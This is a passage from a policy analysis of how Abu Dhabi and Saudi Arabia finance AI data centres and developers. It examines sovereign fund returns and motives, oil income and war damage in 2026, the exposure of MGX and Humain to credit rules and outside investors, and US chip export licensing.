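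In practice the state might react slowly. If it behaved like the companies that Gormsen and Huber studied, a rise of 2.5 points would at first raise its hurdle rate by only about 0.6 points, to 8.6%, and it would still build. Those companies adjusted more over longer periods, and it is uncertain whether a sovereign wealth fund would adjust the way they did.

A credit rule can also slightly raise the state's opportunity cost of owning data centres. If banks lend less and builders will pay 9% for a loan, a fund may prefer lending at 9% to owning a data centre that earns 10%, because lenders get paid first. But the money would still go into data centres, so this does little to slow AI.

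Interest rates would be a poor substitute for credit rules for slowing AI. A central bank sets them for the whole economy to control inflation, and cannot raise them for data centres alone. A rise large enough to deter Abu Dhabi from investing would hurt house buyers and small businesses first.

### How long state funds can wait

People who expect Gulf money to keep flowing often describe it as patient and cheap, meaning that the funds can wait decades and will accept low returns. The evidence that they can wait is better than the evidence that they will accept low returns.

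An investor can be forced to sell early if somebody can demand the money back, as a bank's depositors can. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Portfolios* (Dyck and Morse, 2011) explains that sovereign wealth funds are usually expected to take a longer view because they have no such near-term liabilities. According to FCLTGlobal's *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, traditional pension funds have moved towards assets they can sell quickly, and sovereign funds have taken over some of their long-term investing.

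However, the state itself can demand money from its fund. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) lists three purposes for these funds, which are saving for later generations, smoothing out the government's income, and holding strategic investments. A fund meant to smooth income has to pay out in bad years. Kiribati, a Pacific island state, set up a fund in 1956 with a tax on foreign companies' production of guano (bird droppings used as fertiliser). The guano ran out in 1979, and the fund's earnings came to supply 30% of the government's revenue. A government that relies on its fund that heavily is in effect a creditor, even though no contract obliges the fund to pay.

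So legal freedom to wait does not determine how long a fund will wait. Monk, in *Sovereign Wealth Funds Can Profit by Going Long*, thought these funds could have infinite horizons but only a select few had managed even to plan over decades. Losses along the way matter too, and a minister who has to explain a bad year would probably care about them. Alsweilem, Kritzman and Rietveld, in *Optimal multi-horizon portfolios with forward-looking expectations and loss aversion*, built a method for choosing sovereign funds' investments that assumes long-term investors care about interim losses as well as the final result.

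The funds' record in crises is mixed. Dixon recounts that in 2007, just before the financial crisis, the United States proposed keeping markets open to sovereign wealth funds. That November the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), an older and more conventional fund than Mubadala, put $7.5 billion into Citigroup, an American bank with heavy mortgage losses. ADIA was willing to buy when many investors were selling, but it asked for an expensive 11% a year until its investment converted into shares. By the time the conversions began in 2010, Citigroup's shares had lost most of their value.

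In spring 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, Saudi Arabia moved $40 billion of its foreign reserves to PIF. The fund bought shares in companies such as Boeing, Disney and Facebook at depressed prices, then sold many of them within months, which looks more like bargain hunting than patient investing. Norway's government withdrew a record of about 300 billion kroner from its own fund that year to help pay for pandemic spending.

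These cases fit the idea that state funds can buy when lenders pull back, so a Gulf fund might invest in AI just when credit tightens. They do not show that such a fund will keep its investments for decades.

### What return the funds require

None of the Gulf investors in AI appears to publish a hurdle rate. The nearest substitute is the funds' past returns, which vary widely.

| Fund | Period | Average return a year |
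|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | 10 years to 2025 | 10.3% |
| Mubadala | 5 years to 2025 | 10.7% |
| ADIA | 30 years to 2025 | 7.2% |
| ADIA | 20 years to 2025 | 6.6% |
| PIF | 2017 to 2025 | 5.8% |
| GIC (Singapore, for comparison) | 20 years to March 2026 | 5.6% |

Mubadala's figures come from its results statement, carried by Zawya, and ADIA's come from The National's *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Adia says tech remains major investment theme* (2026). GIC's *Report on the Management of the Government’s Portfolio for the Year 2025/26* gives the Singaporean fund's return as 3.4% after inflation. The table does not rank the funds because the figures cover different periods and use different methods.

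PIF (2026) attributed part of its result to lower valuations and to long-term investments meant to transform the Saudi economy. A year earlier, PIF (2025) had reported an average return of 7.2% a year since 2017. If the two figures measure the same thing, PIF must have lost about 4% or 5% in 2025 for the average to fall that far in one year.

A low past return does not prove a low hurdle rate, since PIF may have aimed for 10% and fallen short. Mubadala's record is some evidence against the "cheap money" view, because a fund earning more than 10% has little financial reason to accept 8% on a data centre unless it thinks the data centre is much safer than its other investments.

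The argument about credit rules does not depend on a low hurdle rate, though. A state that needs 11% and refuses to borrow will turn down the 10% project with or without the rule. Its hurdle rate determines which projects it builds, and a credit rule can change that list only if the state relies on lenders. But a fund that needs 12% could get it from the same project by borrowing 40% of the cost at 7%, and it would then have to worry about its lenders like any other builder.

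### Strategy or profit

A government may also accept a lower return to pursue goals other than profit. According to Hancock, Saudi Arabia aims for AI to contribute 12% of its economic output by the end of the decade, and the UAE aims for 40% by 2031. Mubadala's chief operating officer once told Euromoney that the fund invests "not only for financial gain" but also to help diversify Abu Dhabi's economy.

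Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put this into a formal model. A government divides its budget among data, computing, models and "norms" (local languages and values), and each adds to an index of national control over AI, with diminishing returns. The government should keep spending on an item as long as

gain in the index from the next unit of money > μ ÷ α

where μ is the value of public money in its other uses and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government puts on control as against openness to foreign technology. For India they set α at 0.7 and take older estimates of μ between 1.54 and 2.17, which puts the bar between 2.2 and 3.1. They assume that Saudi Arabia and the UAE have a lower μ and a high α, and so a lower bar.

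That condition does not include the project's profit, so if the model were right, even a data centre that lost money could be worth building. But Singh and Sengupta assume the Gulf values rather than estimating them, and μ would rise if the government ran short of money.

Dyck and Morse assembled the holdings of 20 large sovereign wealth funds from 1999 to 2008, worth about $2 trillion, and tested whether the funds invested like ordinary long-term investors or like development agencies. Funds put far more into domestic industries that their governments had named in national plans. However, the model explained only 14.4% of the variation in what the funds held. Development aims accounted for 45% of that explained portion, or about 6.5% of all the variation.

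The funds also differed a great deal, so it would be a mistake to assign one motive to all the Gulf funds. Financial aims accounted for almost all of what the model could explain about Norway's fund and GIC, while development aims accounted for more than half for Kuwait's fund and the Investment Corporation of Dubai.

Strategic investors are not necessarily patient either. Bernstein and colleagues found that funds with politicians involved in their management tended to support domestic companies and to buy where price-to-earnings ratios were already high, and those ratios then fell. Funds that relied on outside managers showed the opposite pattern. The study could not establish that the politicians caused the difference, but the finding is relevant to PIF, chaired by the Saudi crown prince, and to MGX, chaired by the UAE's national security adviser.

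Defenders of the funds reply that the funds are run for returns, and signatories of the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code for sovereign wealth funds, say they aim to maximise risk-adjusted financial returns. But investors seem to treat sovereign funds somewhat differently from private ones. In a survey of earlier research, Fotak reports that a company's share price typically rises by 1% to 3% when a sovereign fund buys in, compared with 5% when a comparable private investor does.

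MGX supports the reply better than the code does. According to a television report on Dailymotion, its partners receive carried interest, a share of the profits, and its outside investors are eager for returns. Buyout funds commonly pay carried interest only after investors have earned about 8% a year. MGX's terms are private, but managers paid this way have a personal reason to avoid projects that serve only national policy.

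Both views are probably right about different channels. MGX's holdings in American developers look like investments made for profit. They are small, spread across rivals and give MGX no known say in how the companies are run. Dyck and Morse counted only stakes above 5% as active. Data centres abroad give MGX more control, but it shares them with BlackRock and other investors who want a commercial return.

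The campuses fit the development view best because they are domestic projects in an industry that both governments have made a national priority. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are therefore likely to accept their lowest returns there, and can keep building through a credit squeeze as long as they have the money.

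## What does limit Gulf spending: oil income, war, borrowing and outside investors

Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia do not need a lender's approval when they pay in cash, but their spending is then limited by how much cash they have, and they earn most of it from oil. Since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Iranian attacks have disrupted oil exports and damaged data centres around the Gulf. Both states have also started to pay for AI partly with money from lenders and outside investors, which exposes them to some of the rules and demands they avoid when they spend their own.

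### How oil income reaches the funds

Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, pays royalties, taxes and dividends to the emirate's government. The government covers its spending first and passes any surplus to its funds, chiefly ADIA. In a bad year it can take money back from them. Mubadala pays for much of its new investment by selling older holdings, so it depends less on any single year's oil income.

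In Abu Dhabi, the same officials oversee the state oil company, Adnoc, and the sovereign wealth funds. The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026) describes a June meeting of the emirate's Supreme Council, which sets policy on finance, investment and natural resources. The council reviewed Adnoc alongside ADIA, Mubadala and L'imad, a newer state holding company, and Sheikh Tahnoon set out the council's role in monitoring them. The council could therefore weigh the emirate's budget against its AI investments if Abu Dhabi had to choose between them.

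Abu Dhabi has enough savings that a few months of lost oil exports need not stop MGX from investing. The National put ADIA's assets at about $1.187 trillion. At its 20-year average return of 6.6%, ADIA would gain about $78 billion in an average year without any new oil money, while MGX aims to complete $10 billion of deals a year. Much of ADIA's gain would be on paper, though, and some years bring losses.

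Saudi Arabia has less room to spend. Aramco pays most of its royalties, taxes and dividends into the state budget. PIF receives dividends on its stake of about 16% in Aramco, and otherwise relies on state transfers, borrowing and earnings from its investments. Many of those investments are building projects inside the kingdom that will need more money before they earn any.

Saudi Arabia also has a far larger population to support. Before the war, the International Monetary Fund estimated that the kingdom needed an oil price of about $90 a barrel to balance its budget, while the UAE needed about $50. Brent crude, the international benchmark, stood at around $72 just before the fighting began, so the UAE had money to spare while Saudi Arabia was already running a deficit.

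### What the war did to oil income

Iran targeted its neighbours' income mainly by effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Gulf. The International Energy Agency called the closure the largest oil supply disruption in history, according to The Next Web, and Brent crude peaked at nearly $120 a barrel.

A higher price makes up for some of the lost sales, because

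oil income = price per barrel × barrels exported

At $120 a barrel, a country could lose 40% of its oil exports and still earn as much as it did at $72. This is the most favourable case, because the peak price did not last.

Both states have pipelines to ports outside the strait. Saudi Arabia's runs to the Red Sea and can carry several times as much oil as the Emirati one, which ends at Fujairah on the Gulf of Oman. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that the war disrupted Fujairah too. The UAE therefore probably lost a larger share of its exports than Saudi Arabia did, although it entered the war with stronger finances.

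For a time, the UAE seemed worried about running short of dollars. In April 2026, Fortune carried a Wall Street Journal report that the country was in talks with the US government about possible financial support. Emirati officials had reportedly warned that they might have to use the Chinese yuan or other currencies if dollars ran low.

The UAE keeps its currency at a fixed rate to the dollar, so it needs a steady supply of dollars, which oil exports normally provide. It could run short even though its sovereign wealth funds hold more than $2 trillion, because not all of that is in cash. About 59% of Mubadala's portfolio is in private equity, property and infrastructure, and a building or a stake in a private company can take months to sell. The talk of yuan may also have been a way to press Washington for help.

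### Whether the funds cut back

Investors who depend on Gulf money expected the funds to pull back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Disappearing Gulf Capital* argued that the war could redirect sovereign money to domestic needs, which would hurt large American technology companies and investment managers.

Early figures do not show this happening. The five biggest spenders (PIF, Mubadala, ADIA, L'imad and the Qatar Investment Authority) spent almost $26 billion from March to May 2026, a faster rate than over the previous five years, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that most of it went to developed markets. Both articles used figures from Global SWF, a company that tracks state investors.

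The funds' managers gave the same account. The UAE's investment minister told AFP (2026) that the country's funds were still investing at home and abroad. Camilla Languille, who runs Mubadala's private equity investments, was asked about it all week at a conference in May and said, "The strategy does not change" (Bloomberg, *Iran War Tests Wall Street Firms' Addiction to Mideast Money*, 2026).

Officials have good reason to sound calm in a crisis, so the spending figures are better evidence than their statements. But funds often negotiate large deals for months, so some of the money spent in spring 2026 probably reflects decisions made before the war. The totals also cover every industry, and Global SWF's count does not show how much went to AI.

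PIF and ADIA differed from the other funds by putting most of their new money, about 70%, into emerging markets rather than the rich countries where the leading AI developers are based. The National's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* (2026) reported that since the war began PIF had put $6.1 billion into emerging markets and $2.43 billion into developed ones, while ADIA had put in $3.32 billion and $1.58 billion respectively.

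### PIF's retreat from foreign markets

PIF's holdings of US-listed shares peaked at the end of 2021, and nearly all of the decline since then came before the war.

| Date | PIF's reported US-listed holdings |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $56.7 billion |
| June 2025 | $23.8 billion |
| September 2025 | $19.4 billion |
| December 2025 | $12.95 billion |
| March 2026 | $12 billion |
| September 2026 | About $29 billion, including $23.25 billion in SpaceX |

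The 2021 figure comes from EnterpriseAM, and the mid-2025 figures come from Semafor's *PIF reduces US stock holdings ahead of crown prince's DC visit* (2025). EnterpriseAM's *Tale of two funds* reports that by March 2026 PIF was down to four companies, mainly Uber and the video game maker Electronic Arts.

The total jumped in September because SpaceX had gone public in June, which brought PIF's shares in it into the count. PIF already owned most of those shares, so the jump does not show a change in strategy. Without SpaceX, the total fell again, to about $6 billion. These filings leave out private companies, so they are a poor measure of how much PIF invests in America. In 2025, for example, PIF and two American investment firms agreed to buy all of Electronic Arts for $55 billion. The deal would remove PIF's stake from the count even as PIF spent more on the company.

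PIF's target for foreign investment is clearer evidence of retreat. In April 2026 it cut the share of its money meant for investments abroad from 30% to 20%, according to EnterpriseAM. If the target covers all of PIF's roughly $900 billion, the cut removes $90 billion from that share. Shares in AI developers and data centres abroad must compete for what remains, while campuses in Saudi Arabia can draw on the larger domestic share.

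Companies that PIF owns have felt the pressure too. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt for the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF had been "explicit that portfolio companies must reduce their draw on the sovereign". This is an outside adviser's account, but it is consistent with Humain's efforts since then to raise money from many other sources.

PIF still made an exception for AI. It ordered at least $1 billion of shares in SpaceX's listing two months after it cut its foreign investment target, and Humain had put $3 billion into xAI earlier in the year.

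### The share sales in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi has also sold American shares. On 28 May 2026 the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in a headline that an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund had sold billions of dollars of US shares, and commented that even the paymaster was short of money. The headline did not name the fund, but it was probably Mubadala, which sold $1.9 billion of shares in the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries that month, after selling $1.2 billion in March.

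EnterpriseAM read the May sale as Mubadala taking advantage of high prices, which seems right. Mubadala got about $86.50 a share, more than double the March price, and kept 73% of the company. The March sale looks more like an attempt to raise cash, because it came in the first weeks of the war and at the lower price, although Mubadala could have planned it earlier.

Either way, the sums are small for Mubadala. In May it sold 22 million GlobalFoundries shares, which cut its stake by four percentage points to 73%. That implies GlobalFoundries has roughly 550 million shares, so Mubadala's remaining stake was worth about $35 billion at the sale price. Mubadala could raise much more from it before having to draw on an AI investment.

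The growth of Mubadala's US-listed portfolio at the same time may not mean that it was buying American shares. EnterpriseAM reported that the portfolio grew by 25% in the first quarter of 2026, to $20.5 billion. GlobalFoundries alone could have made up as much as $18 billion of that total, so a rise in its share price may explain most of the growth.

### How Humain plans to pay for its campuses

Humain's target of 3 gigawatts by 2030 is expensive even for a state. If a fully equipped gigawatt costs $40 billion, the whole programme would cost $120 billion, equal to 13% of PIF's assets. If customers supplied all the chips and servers, Humain would pay only for buildings, power and cooling, which are about 30% of the cost in the data used by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That would still be around $36 billion. Humain has also spoken of more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Hancock.

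Humain has so far arranged much less money than either figure. Besides the $2.6 billion in cash from Aramco, it signed loan agreements worth up to $667 million in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The loans will pay for chips, substations and grid connections. They are the first under a January plan to lend up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts. At $40 billion a gigawatt, 250 megawatts would cost $10 billion, so the full $1.2 billion would cover 12% of that.

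These loans come from the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state body chaired by the minister of economy and planning. The fund is not a bank with depositors, and no foreign supervisor can tell it to lend less, so a credit rule would have almost as little effect on these loans as on PIF's equity. The loans are another way Humain depends on the Saudi budget, so a fall in oil income could reduce them.

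Humain also wants to supplement its state funding with a $2.5 billion data centre fund raised from Saudi and foreign investors, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Hancock. It aims to list its shares in both Riyadh and New York by 2029. Together with Aramco's cash, the fund would give Humain $5.1 billion of equity. If lenders covered 70% of project costs, that equity would support $17 billion of construction, enough for a little over 0.4 gigawatts of capacity, including chips.

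A listing could raise more money, and Davis argued that it would also make borrowing cheaper, because lenders could rely on audited accounts. But he saw a problem with the timing, because in 2029 Humain would be selling shares to the public with most of its construction still to be done. Investors who doubted that customers would come could refuse to buy or offer a low price.

Humain is trying to secure those customers by investing in them. It plans a separate $10 billion fund for AI companies, and its chief executive said it would back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. The fund may fill some data centres, but as with xAI, Humain would be financing its own customers, so outside shareholders would probably value that income less.

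### The outside investors in MGX's fund

Abu Dhabi has raised far more from outsiders, though it appears to need the money less. MGX's first fund, at $49 billion, was the emirate's first effort to raise outside money on this scale, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Its investors include other sovereign wealth funds from the region, pension funds from around the world and other large institutions.

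The $49 billion consists of commitments, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. Investors in such a fund normally contract to provide a set amount, and the manager calls for the money as it finds investments. MGX had already backed 14 companies from the fund when the fund closed, according to its statement quoted by Reddy. At $10 billion a year, $49 billion would pay for about five years of deals. During that time, MGX's spending depends more on its investors providing the money they committed than on the price of oil.

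Some of these investors answer to regulators outside Abu Dhabi. A government could bar its pension funds from investing with a foreign state, or make insurers hold more capital against such investments. The harm to MGX would depend on how much money comes from pension funds and insurers, and MGX has not published that figure. If pension funds had promised a fifth of the total and their governments all barred them from the next fund, an otherwise identical fund would still have about $39 billion.

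A new rule would also come after the investors in the first fund had signed. A legislature would be reluctant to make its pension funds break a contract, so the rule would mostly affect what MGX could raise next time.

Outside investors also limit MGX because they want a return. If the AI companies in the fund lose value, pension funds can decline to invest in the next one, and MGX would have to shrink or go back to Abu Dhabi for money. MGX chose to accept this limit, and Abu Dhabi could replace the outside money as long as it had the cash.

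### How much of the AI Infrastructure Partnership credit rules could touch

Bank lending matters most in MGX's partnership with BlackRock and Microsoft. The partnership plans to raise $30 billion in equity and invest up to $100 billion in total (BlackRock, 2024), so lenders would supply up to $70 billion.

If the equity stays at $30 billion, the most the partnership can spend depends on how much of each project lenders will finance:

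total spending = equity ÷ (1 − debt share)

| Debt share | Borrowed | Total spending | Change from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $70 billion | $100 billion | None |
| 60% | $45 billion | $75 billion | −25% |
| 50% | $30 billion | $60 billion | −40% |
| 40% | $20 billion | $50 billion | −50% |

A hard cap on borrowing would be a powerful limit here. If debt could cover no more than half the cost, the partners would need another $20 billion of equity to carry out the full plan. If MGX supplied a quarter of that, its share would be $5 billion, about what it normally spends on deals in half a year.

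No regulator imposes such a cap on the partnership, though, and raising banks' capital requirements would do much less. Raising the risk weight from 130% to 200%, as considered earlier, might reduce bank lending by 13% to 25%. If banks provided all $70 billion, the partnership would lose about $9 billion to $18 billion. If they provided half and the rest came from bonds and private credit funds, it would lose $5 billion to $9 billion, or less than a tenth of the plan. Private lenders would probably replace some of the lost lending, at a higher price.

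Any loss would fall mainly on data centres in the United States, where the partnership meant to spend most of the money.

### Attacks on data centres

In early March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* described this as the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. Iran's state news agency said the Bahrain site had supported the American military. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a video threatening the Stargate UAE campus.

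Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again after a ceasefire collapsed in July, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). By then, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. An outage that long hurts a cloud company more than the cost of repairing the building, because its customers pay for a service they expect always to work.

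Work on the large campuses continued. Satellite images suggested that Stargate UAE was still progressing in July, and The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reported in September that state-backed companies in the UAE were still building. Humain said its schedule was unaffected. Soliman (2026), in *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans*, argued that the strikes had failed to create the hesitation Iran wanted and that the reasons for building in the Gulf had not changed.

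Soliman is right that the owners kept going, but that was to be expected, since Abu Dhabi is building on its own land for national reasons. American companies can choose where to rent, so their choices are a better test of the war's effect. The model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues is the most careful attempt to estimate how the war affects those choices.

The model values a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, in each of ten countries. It adds up 12 years of revenue, subtracts costs and taxes, and adds the estimated value of the business at the end. It counts later money for less, using a discount rate of about 6% a year after inflation. The result, called the life-cycle value, is roughly $10 billion in the United States.

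Before the war, the UAE ranked first among the ten countries, 3.5% above the United States. Its advantage was speed, at about 22 months from approval to first operation compared with 24 in the United States. The model then adds the effects of war.

| Scenario for the UAE | Delay | Rise in building costs other than IT equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | Value compared with the United States |
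|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

Most of the loss in value comes from delay. In the American version of the model, a six-month delay costs $353 million, or about 3.5% of the value, which is as much as the UAE's whole lead. Chips and servers are the largest expense and cost about the same everywhere, so a rise in other building costs matters less.

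GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* also found that the total cost of a 100-megawatt data centre is similar in the UAE and the United States, though it left out differences in the time needed to connect to the grid. If the UAE has no real cost advantage and the war removes its speed advantage, an American company has little financial reason to prefer it.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction. The 22-month figure rests largely on Stargate UAE, a single project that was still under construction. The model also leaves out Saudi Arabia and assumes the same revenue in every country. A 5% change in revenue would alter the value by about 8.5%, more than the gap between the two countries in any of the three scenarios.

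War insurance could cost much more than the model assumes. One estimate quoted in the same study put the price at $5 million for $100 million of cover, 19 times the pre-war price. That is 5% of the insured amount, ten times the 0.5% assumed in the short-war scenario. At that price, the model's assumption would hold only if the owner insured just a tenth of the building's value.

Full cover would be far more expensive, at $200 million a year for a $4 billion data centre. In the model, revenue is nearly $200 million a month when the chips are new, so the premium would take about one month's revenue each year, or 8%. By the model's rule of thumb, losing that much revenue would reduce the value by around 14%.

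The model also leaves out the chance that an attack destroys the building or shuts it down. A new data centre of this size that went offline for four months, as Amazon's did, would lose up to $800 million in revenue, while a full year's delay in opening costs $543 million in the American version of the model.

Finally, the model assumes the owner is a large technology company that pays from its own cash flow. It includes no loans, so it doesn't cover what happens if banks refuse to lend in a war zone. War would therefore be harder on a private builder than the figures suggest, but easier on a state, which can skip the insurance and carry the risk itself. For Abu Dhabi, a campus worth 2% or even 8% less than its American equivalent may still be well worth having.

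Abu Dhabi cannot take on the risks faced by the people who work there. One workforce report cited by Just Security estimated that about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists had been educated in the country, against more than half in Saudi Arabia. Foreign specialists can leave quickly, so the UAE is more exposed than Saudi Arabia to losing staff, though its finances are stronger.

### Which limits a regulator could use on purpose

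Oil prices and Iranian missiles have probably affected Gulf AI plans in 2026 more than any financial rule has, but nobody can use them as AI policy. Governments influence both through sanctions, oil reserves and ceasefires, though for much larger reasons. A government that kept the Strait of Hormuz closed to slow data centres would wreck its own economy before it slowed them. PIF's retrenchment is also a Saudi decision that Riyadh can reverse.

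Foreign regulators could deliberately tighten only the limits that come with outside money the Gulf states chose to take. Bank supervisors could make loans to the AI Infrastructure Partnership more expensive. Governments could restrict what their pension funds and insurers put into MGX's next fund. If Humain lists in New York, the US securities regulator could demand fuller disclosure about its customers and its dealings with the Saudi state, which might lower the price investors would pay. The regulator could not limit how much Humain builds, and Humain could avoid the disclosure demands by listing only in Riyadh.

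These powers mostly affect data centres abroad, with less effect on new shares in AI developers and the least on campuses in the Gulf. Their strength also depends on circumstances regulators do not control, such as oil income. When oil income is high, Abu Dhabi can replace a missing lender or pension fund with its own money, and it probably still could in 2026. Saudi Arabia was already short of money before the war, so a rule that made outside capital scarcer would slow Humain sooner than Abu Dhabi's MGX.

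## Chip export licences: how they work and whom they reach

Abu Dhabi can pay for land, buildings and power with its own money, but it cannot make the chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the ones it wants, and many Gulf buyers can receive them only under a US export licence, which permits the sale of controlled goods to a named foreign buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issues these licences. A campus needs chips however it is financed, so licensing can reach projects built without borrowing, which credit rules do not.

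### Which chips need a licence

BIS sorts chips mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the 2023 AI boom, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The top control category, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800. It also includes some chips that have a TPP as low as 1,600 but perform well for their size, because otherwise a company could sell the same computing capacity as several smaller chips. A second category, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips, and related categories cover servers that contain either kind.

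Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, but American law still applies to them. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can control goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that in January 2025 BIS extended this rule to 3A090 chips from anywhere in the world, provided they have a sufficient American connection. The controls still apply after delivery, so sending a chip on from Abu Dhabi to another country, or handing it to another company in the UAE, can require a new licence.

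### What BIS examines and what it can demand

The exporter applies for the licence. This is usually the chip or server maker, or an American cloud company equipping its own site abroad. The application names the ultimate consignee (the company that finally receives the goods) and the end users, and describes what they will do with the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews it, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy normally can too. BIS can then refuse the application, approve fewer chips or attach conditions. This gives it more power over a data centre than a bank supervisor has, because it can withhold the chips rather than only make the project more expensive.

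In a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) required applicants to list remote end users who are in China, Russia, Iran or several other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. Remote end users are those who use the chips over the internet. The rule does not cover Gulf sales, but it gives an idea of how much BIS may ask. BIS has the same concern in the Gulf, because a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in Abu Dhabi.

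Licence conditions for the Gulf have covered the physical security of the site, cybersecurity, reporting and remote use, though the full terms are not public. They also aim to prevent diversion, which means passing chips to someone who could not have bought them directly. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that some Emirati companies have already built compliance systems to meet such conditions.

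Enforcement is harder once the chips are in the Gulf. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who can check that the chips are where they should be, which is a feasible way to detect large-scale theft. Nvidia usually sells its newest chips in racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne, so 35,000 chips would fill fewer than 500 racks. An inspector could count those in a day or two, but the count would not show who is using the chips.

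If BIS finds a violation, it can seek a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, and serious cases can lead to prison. BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, which cuts the company off from many American goods. A provision called General Prohibition 10 bars people from dealing in an item they know was involved in an export violation. Awareness of a "high probability" of a violation counts as knowledge, so Nvidia would risk breaking the rule by repairing a server it strongly suspected had been diverted.

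The simplest penalty is probably to refuse the next licence. A campus grows in stages over many years, and AI chips become outdated within a few, so its owner has to keep applying for licences to buy more.

### From the 2023 rule to the first Gulf approvals

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, concentrated on China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to cover three groups of countries, which the bureau labels D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia were in it.

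Since November 2023, companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau have needed a licence wherever they operate, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Dubai.

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips and new controls on the weights of closed AI models, the numbers produced in training that the developer keeps secret. The rule divided countries into tiers, in which close allies could buy fairly freely and embargoed countries could not buy at all. The countries in between, including the UAE and Saudi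 Arabia, would each have had an ordinary limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with more for companies that qualified for special authorisation.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to replace it. This helped the Gulf states less than it seemed to, because the 2023 licence requirement still applied to every large sale.

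In the autumn of 2025, the Commerce Department first issued licences to American companies that run their own data centres in the UAE. G42 had to wait until November, when the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for it and Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

| Company | Chips sought | Approved in November 2025 | Delivered by early July 2026 |
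|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 a year | Up to 35,000 | A "first batch" of unknown size |
| Humain | 600,000 over three years | Up to 35,000 | At least some, from December 2025 |

Commerce approved about a third of the chips G42 wanted for a single year and less than 6% of Humain's total of 600,000, based on Just Security's figures for chips sought and delivered. Humain's total came from a press release, so it may have been more an ambition than a request.

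According to the same article, 35,000 of these chips fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE need 70,000 chips, and the full 5 gigawatts would need 1.75 million. G42's licence therefore covered enough chips for half of the first phase, or 2% of the whole campus, although OpenAI and Oracle could bring in their own chips under separate licences.

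The Trump administration was slow to issue licences, but it was willing to approve more computing power than the withdrawn Diffusion Rule would ordinarily have allowed. A GB300 scores at least twice as high as an H100, so G42's 35,000 chips alone exceeded the ordinary limit that the rule would have set for the entire UAE over three years.

### The rule of 10 July 2026

BIS replaced this case-by-case approach for the UAE's largest buyers with a regulation, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. It took effect on 10 July 2026, the day BIS announced it. BIS moved the UAE out of D:3 and D:4, the groups for chemical, biological and missile concerns, and into A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. Gulf News reported that the UAE was the first Arab country to get this status (Ata 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*).

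The Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) leads with easier exports of Nvidia chips, military equipment, satellites and spacecraft. For most of these goods, the change works through a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets a seller ship sensitive items without an individual licence if it meets certain conditions and keeps records.

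Moving a country from Country Group D:4 to A:5 would normally end the licence requirement for AI chips shipped there, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE. A shipment is exempt only if the ultimate consignee and all the end users are on a three-part list of approved entities, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations.

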